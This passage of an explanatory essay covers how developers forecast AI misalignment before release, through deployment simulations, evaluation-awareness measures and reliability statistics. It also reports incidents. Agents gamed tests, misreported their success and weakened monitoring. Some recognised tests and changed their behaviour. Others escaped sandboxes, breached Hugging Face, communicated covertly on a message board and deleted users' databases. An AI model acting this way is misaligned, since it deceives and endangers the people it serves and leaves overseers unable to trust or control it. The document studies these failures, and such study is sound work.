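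An earlier version of the analysis had looked better for the simulation (*p* = 0.20) because it listed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast. Williams and colleagues corrected this error after seeing the outcomes, along with another that had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The simulation still beat the forecasts from difficult prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but they don't treat that result as confirmatory because the correction came so late. The forecasts they registered in March, before the release, showed no clear advantage over either alternative.

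Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better where rates changed. It had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition a bad forecast wherever the rate changed a lot. It also groups the categories by how much their rates changed, which nobody knows before the release.

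Before release, a developer can sort the categories of misbehaviour only by the change that the simulation forecasts. The simulation forecast that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the forecast direction. In the other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall, but the behaviour became more common.

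### Where the largest error came from

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation estimated a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 21 times as high.

Two things can make such a forecast wrong. The old conversations may differ from those that people have with the new model, or the simulated setting may differ from the real one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by running another simulation, this time starting from GPT-5.4's own conversations. Call the original forecast *F*, the rate in the new simulation *S*, and the real rate *A*. Then

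*F* / *A* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *A*).

The first ratio isolates the effect of using old conversations, because *F* and *S* use the same model and simulated setting. The second isolates the effect of the simulated setting, because *S* and *A* use the same model on the same kind of conversation. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

With a perfectly faithful setting, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The setting must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, forecasts for later models should not have errors this large. However, the decomposition needs data from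 after the release, so a developer can't use it to find out which current forecasts are badly wrong.

The conversations also vary over time. In the typical category, the rate for a single model varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during the period. Still, it may be better to draw the old conversations from the last few weeks before a release instead of the longer period the team used.

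### Finding a new misbehaviour

A forecast of rates covers only misbehaviours on the list. Williams and colleagues tested whether the audit in the third step could find others by running it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. They found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

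This retrospective test is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the researchers already knew that the behaviour existed and what it looked like. They call the result "limited positive evidence", since it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Finding a behaviour is also different from predicting its rate. By the time of GPT-5.4, the team had a name and a frozen grader for calculator hacking, but their forecast of its rate was still off by a factor of 21.

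The third preregistered hypothesis was a forecast that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. The threshold follows from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about 0.5 percent. If there are at most ten new kinds at that rate or higher, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent.

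The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the hypothesis predicted. But the calculation assumes that the audit notices every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence for this is the retrospective test on calculator hacking. "Nothing new will appear" is also likely to be right, like Finley's "no tornado", because new misalignments at this rate seem to be uncommon. The method cannot cover misbehaviours too rare to appear in the sample, a limit OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

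### Agents that use tools

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to simulate. Its next step depends on what each command returns, and the files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this, but the model could then cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of a coding agent's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the results more realistic, they gave the simulating model a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It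 picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all four.

When the team simulated GPT-5.4 using sessions from GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misalignment were close to the real ones. They then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so although the simulation can reproduce a known agent's misalignment rates, its ability to predict a new agent's rates has not been established.

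### Conversations that anyone can use

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 of these conversations, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would behave better in a category.

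Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe a slightly larger version of the experiment. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations did not do this. This is encouraging for auditors, because it means that recorded conversations can expose faults the original models lacked. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

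Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and GPT-5.4's judgments ranked these models almost exactly as Petri did (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that a model's behaviour in everyday conversations gives some information about its behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. If so, neither ranking is much use for predicting rare and serious misbehaviour.

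### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is another reason to prefer real conversations. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the copy classed at least 98.9 percent of transcripts as tests, usually because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classed 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it misjudged involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

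A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it during the test, so a second measure was how often GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the model's behaviour. Metagaming appeared in 62 to 76 percent of transcripts from traditional alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, the third measure, were also far more common in the traditional tests. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

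A forecast can be badly wrong even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 did not detect that the conversations were simulated, but the same kind of simulation produced the forecasting error on calculator hacking.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they are aware of being tested, but this is not always so. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model took more covert actions after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six OpenAI models they examined gave good responses less often in tests than in comparable real situations.

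The researchers' explanation is that models guess what a test is for and sometimes guess wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling the agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect one changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

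One of Anthropic's newest models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found. A tester who saw only the 7 percent rate would underestimate cheating on the unlabelled task almost fivefold.

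Developers now publish figures on evaluation awareness, but these are hard to use to correct a forecast. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43 percent of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's approach, which compares decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, would provide this estimate, and OpenAI is beginning to track it.

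OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness in connection with fixed sets of tests, and how far the results of those tests carry over to real use. It groups deployment simulation separately, with the monitoring of models during training and deployment, and treats adversarial auditing as a third approach. Staff from the research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to the organisation's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026).

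### Predicting whether one task will fail

Even if a user had a perfect forecast that an agent would fail at 30 percent of tasks, they wouldn't know which ones to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how well an agent's own stated confidence identifies the tasks it fails.

An agent's stated confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence for the tasks it completes than for those it fails, which AUROC measures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks and states 70 percent confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding what to check. Another agent with the same success rate states 95 percent for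 every task it completes and 75 percent for every task it fails. Its average confidence of 89 percent is too high, yet a user who checks everything below 80 percent will catch every failure. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities and is lower for better forecasts, is 0.21 for the first agent and 0.17 for the second.

Some failures are unpredictable because the agent doesn't do the same thing twice. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate the agent's consistency as

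*C* = the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. This also limits any forecaster. Someone who knew the exact *p* for every task would still have an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which works out as (1 − *C*)/4. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on some tasks and 10 percent of the time on the rest, *C* is 0.64 and nobody can expect a Brier score below 0.09 when forecasting single attempts.

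Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They identify consistency and predictability as the areas that most need research.

Confidence in completing a task is also a poor guide to what else an agent might do along the way. One of their opening examples is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They measure such violations separately and leave them out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time.

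## What about rare failures and failures that tests missed?

A developer can test an agent thousands of times without seeing a failure, then see one soon after release. There may have been too few tests for a rare failure to turn up, or the tests may have differed from real use in a way that mattered. The failure may also have happened during testing and gone unnoticed because nobody thought to look for it.

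All three could happen in CoinRun. A hundred levels might not include a rare and deadly arrangement of saws, though running more tests would help with that. More tests would not help if the program that generates the levels always puts the coin at the far right, because no level would include a moved coin. They also would not help if the tester recorded only whether the character survived, because an agent that ran past the coin would still count as a success.

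### What a clean test proves

Random testing, as described earlier, puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on an agent's failure rate after *n* clean runs. To see where this limit comes from, suppose an agent fails in a share *r* of its uses. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper limit on *r*, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

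Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *r*) = −2.996. When *r* is small, log(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03 percent, or 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes three million clean runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

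An agent that fails at exactly the upper limit of 0.03 percent would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. An agent that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass it about nine times in ten, and would then fail about ten times in the next million uses. If the 10,000 runs include one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.047 percent.

The formula holds only if the tests are independent. If a tester runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent tests and the limit is 3 percent. The tester must also notice every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles. And, as the moved coin shows, the limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, no matter how many runs there were.

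### Why safety engineers do not rely on testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

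Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a program will keep working. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50 percent. For a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours, testing would have to run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. The same formula works for uses. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an observer who started with no other information should put the chance of a million failure-free uses at about 1 percent.

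Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

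Developers can test language models much faster than flight computers, because they can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for events to happen in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month in use, and engineers could test ten inputs a second, the test would take 16 days. But the advantage depends on how many tests the developer can run compared with how many times people will use the system, and people use chatbots a great deal.

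Finding and fixing failures during testing helps less and less as it goes on, because the common faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

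A developer might instead cite a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, each product had the same unknown chance of success, and the observer started with no opinion about that chance, then the probability that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8 percent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in an important way. Their objection is especially strong for a language model marketed for its ability to do things its predecessors could not.

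A system can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have demonstrated such reliability before the switches had been in use for a long time. Combining tests without failures with a good record and other evidence gives somewhat more confidence, but in their view not nearly enough for the strictest requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

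### Extrapolating from near misses

If two models each get through 1,000 queries without a bad answer, the rule of three gives them the same upper limit on the failure rate, even if one of them came close to giving a bad answer several times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to forecast bad answers over many more queries. They point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day.

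A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. The chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question is its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
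3. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, for example, the worst query should lie near the top 0.001 percent.

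The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel, the line in step 3 is approximately straight. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, the line implies

−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*),

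where *A* and *k* come from the fit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Taking ten times as many queries has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The formula says that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by another third:

| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the worst one |
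|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The forecast can also cover the chance of at least one bad answer across a whole deployment. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 percent.

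### How far the extrapolation holds

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

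The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method underestimated how bad the worst query would be 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell-curve method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

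The researchers also forecast whether a change in a model's standing instructions would lead it to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In each test, the model chose between two actions under instructions drawn from a set of 100,000 covering different jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned action had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. When the misaligned action had never been the more likely choice during testing, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

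The extrapolation depends on the tail of the distribution staying regular, so that the worst queries in a large deployment are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains some feature that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2 percent chance of including at least one such query, but a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86 percent chance. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line can't reflect the feature.

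The method also assumes that people will use the model in the same way as the testers. So, like the search for the humanoid's falls, it would not reveal a proxy goal that shows only in new settings. Jones and colleagues left such shifts for later work, and they note that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. A developer who tests a million queries and expects a billion would need the line to hold over a similar thousandfold increase, but much further into the tail than these experiments went.

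### When the tests come from the wrong place

Some failures that tests miss aren't rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a language model with detailed instructions to look for agents that misreported their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. In one session, an agent said it had finished converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

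The study counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences. These are the severe cases as a share of sessions:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

If 1.8 percent of sessions contain a severe case of misreported success, as in SWE-chat, a tester who examined 300 similar sessions would almost certainly find one. But a forecast of the SWE-chat rate based on Transluce's own sessions would have been more than ten times too low, and collecting more of those sessions would not have corrected it. The 0.0 percent rate for weakened monitoring means at most one case in 3,671 sessions. Even with one case, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate would be about 0.13 percent, far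 below the 1.9 percent in the public data.

Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the users' habits. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The difference is still useful to forecasters because it shows that rates of the same misbehaviour can vary widely between two groups of real users doing broadly similar work. Both rates also depend on the judging model, which could make the same mistakes in both sets.

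### What OpenAI had seen before July 2026

In July 2026, several models escaped their isolated computers while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion largely to agents trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers.

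The general kind of failure was well known. OpenAI compares it with the boat that circled a lagoon for points, and agents had cheated in many evaluations since then. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's assessment, between mid-February and mid-March, of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So a forecaster could have warned in the spring that an agent inside one of these companies might cheat or exceed its permissions.

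More specific signs appeared before the intrusion. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents using such a board, but staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, the people leading it did not know about the board or understand its significance.

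OpenAI found further evidence in the training records, but only when it reviewed them after the incident. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits and shared information with agents they were supposed to work independently of. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents were allowed to delegate work to each other. If so, this resembles goal misgeneralisation. The goals "cooperate with other agents" and "cooperate with other agents when permitted" both fit the training tasks where cooperation was allowed, but they lead to different behaviour on tasks where it was not.

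OpenAI's records could also have helped a forecaster predict where the trouble would start. Before the incident, its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task is a natural distinguishing situation because an agent that wants credit for it can try other ways to get it when an agent that wants to solve it honestly may have to give up.

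After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding systems during this evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. A forecast based on simulated ChatGPT conversations could therefore have been accurate for ChatGPT but far too low for the company's own research systems. Forecasts made shortly before release also come too late for this kind of failure, because the damage happened while OpenAI was still testing the model.

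OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring it applied in its review.

### Other incidents

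In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. This kind of failure was already known, since Replit's coding assistant had earlier deleted a live database. But a warning without a failure rate does little to help users decide whether to give the agent access to a database.

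In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. This suggests that the failure was also of a familiar kind, but in hindsight almost any unauthorised action resembles an earlier one if described broadly enough. The failure would count as successfully predicted only if the earlier cases had led someone to expect agents to interfere with outside websites, and preferably to say how often.

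Developers may also take a long time to discover a failure. In September, OpenAI published six incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October and classed two of them as critical, but it did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anyone scoring a forecast of "no critical incidents" in the meantime would have marked it correct.

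Because these disclosures include only cases in which something went wrong, they can't show how often testing works.

### Finding out why a test missed something

After an incident, a developer can often work out why the tests missed the failure. They can start by searching the saved records of training and testing for the behaviour involved. If it appears there, the developer had enough samples and suitable situations, but either nobody was looking for it or nobody acted on it. If it doesn't, the developer can safely recreate the circumstances of the incident and run the model in them many times. If the model fails often, the original tests were unrepresentative. If it fails rarely even in those circumstances, there were probably too few tests, and the developer can use the rule of three to estimate roughly how many were needed.

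The records suggest that the Hugging Face incident happened mainly because OpenAI failed to look for problems and act on them. Cheating and unauthorised communication were both increasing during training, so OpenAI did not need a larger sample to detect them. Tests in the ChatGPT settings would also have been a poor guide, given the hundredfold effect of those settings. Much of the behaviour that led to the intrusion into another company's systems had occurred before, though the intrusion itself may have been new.

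Such a review is easier after an incident, when investigators know what to search for. But an internal team had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have started searching its training records for both then.
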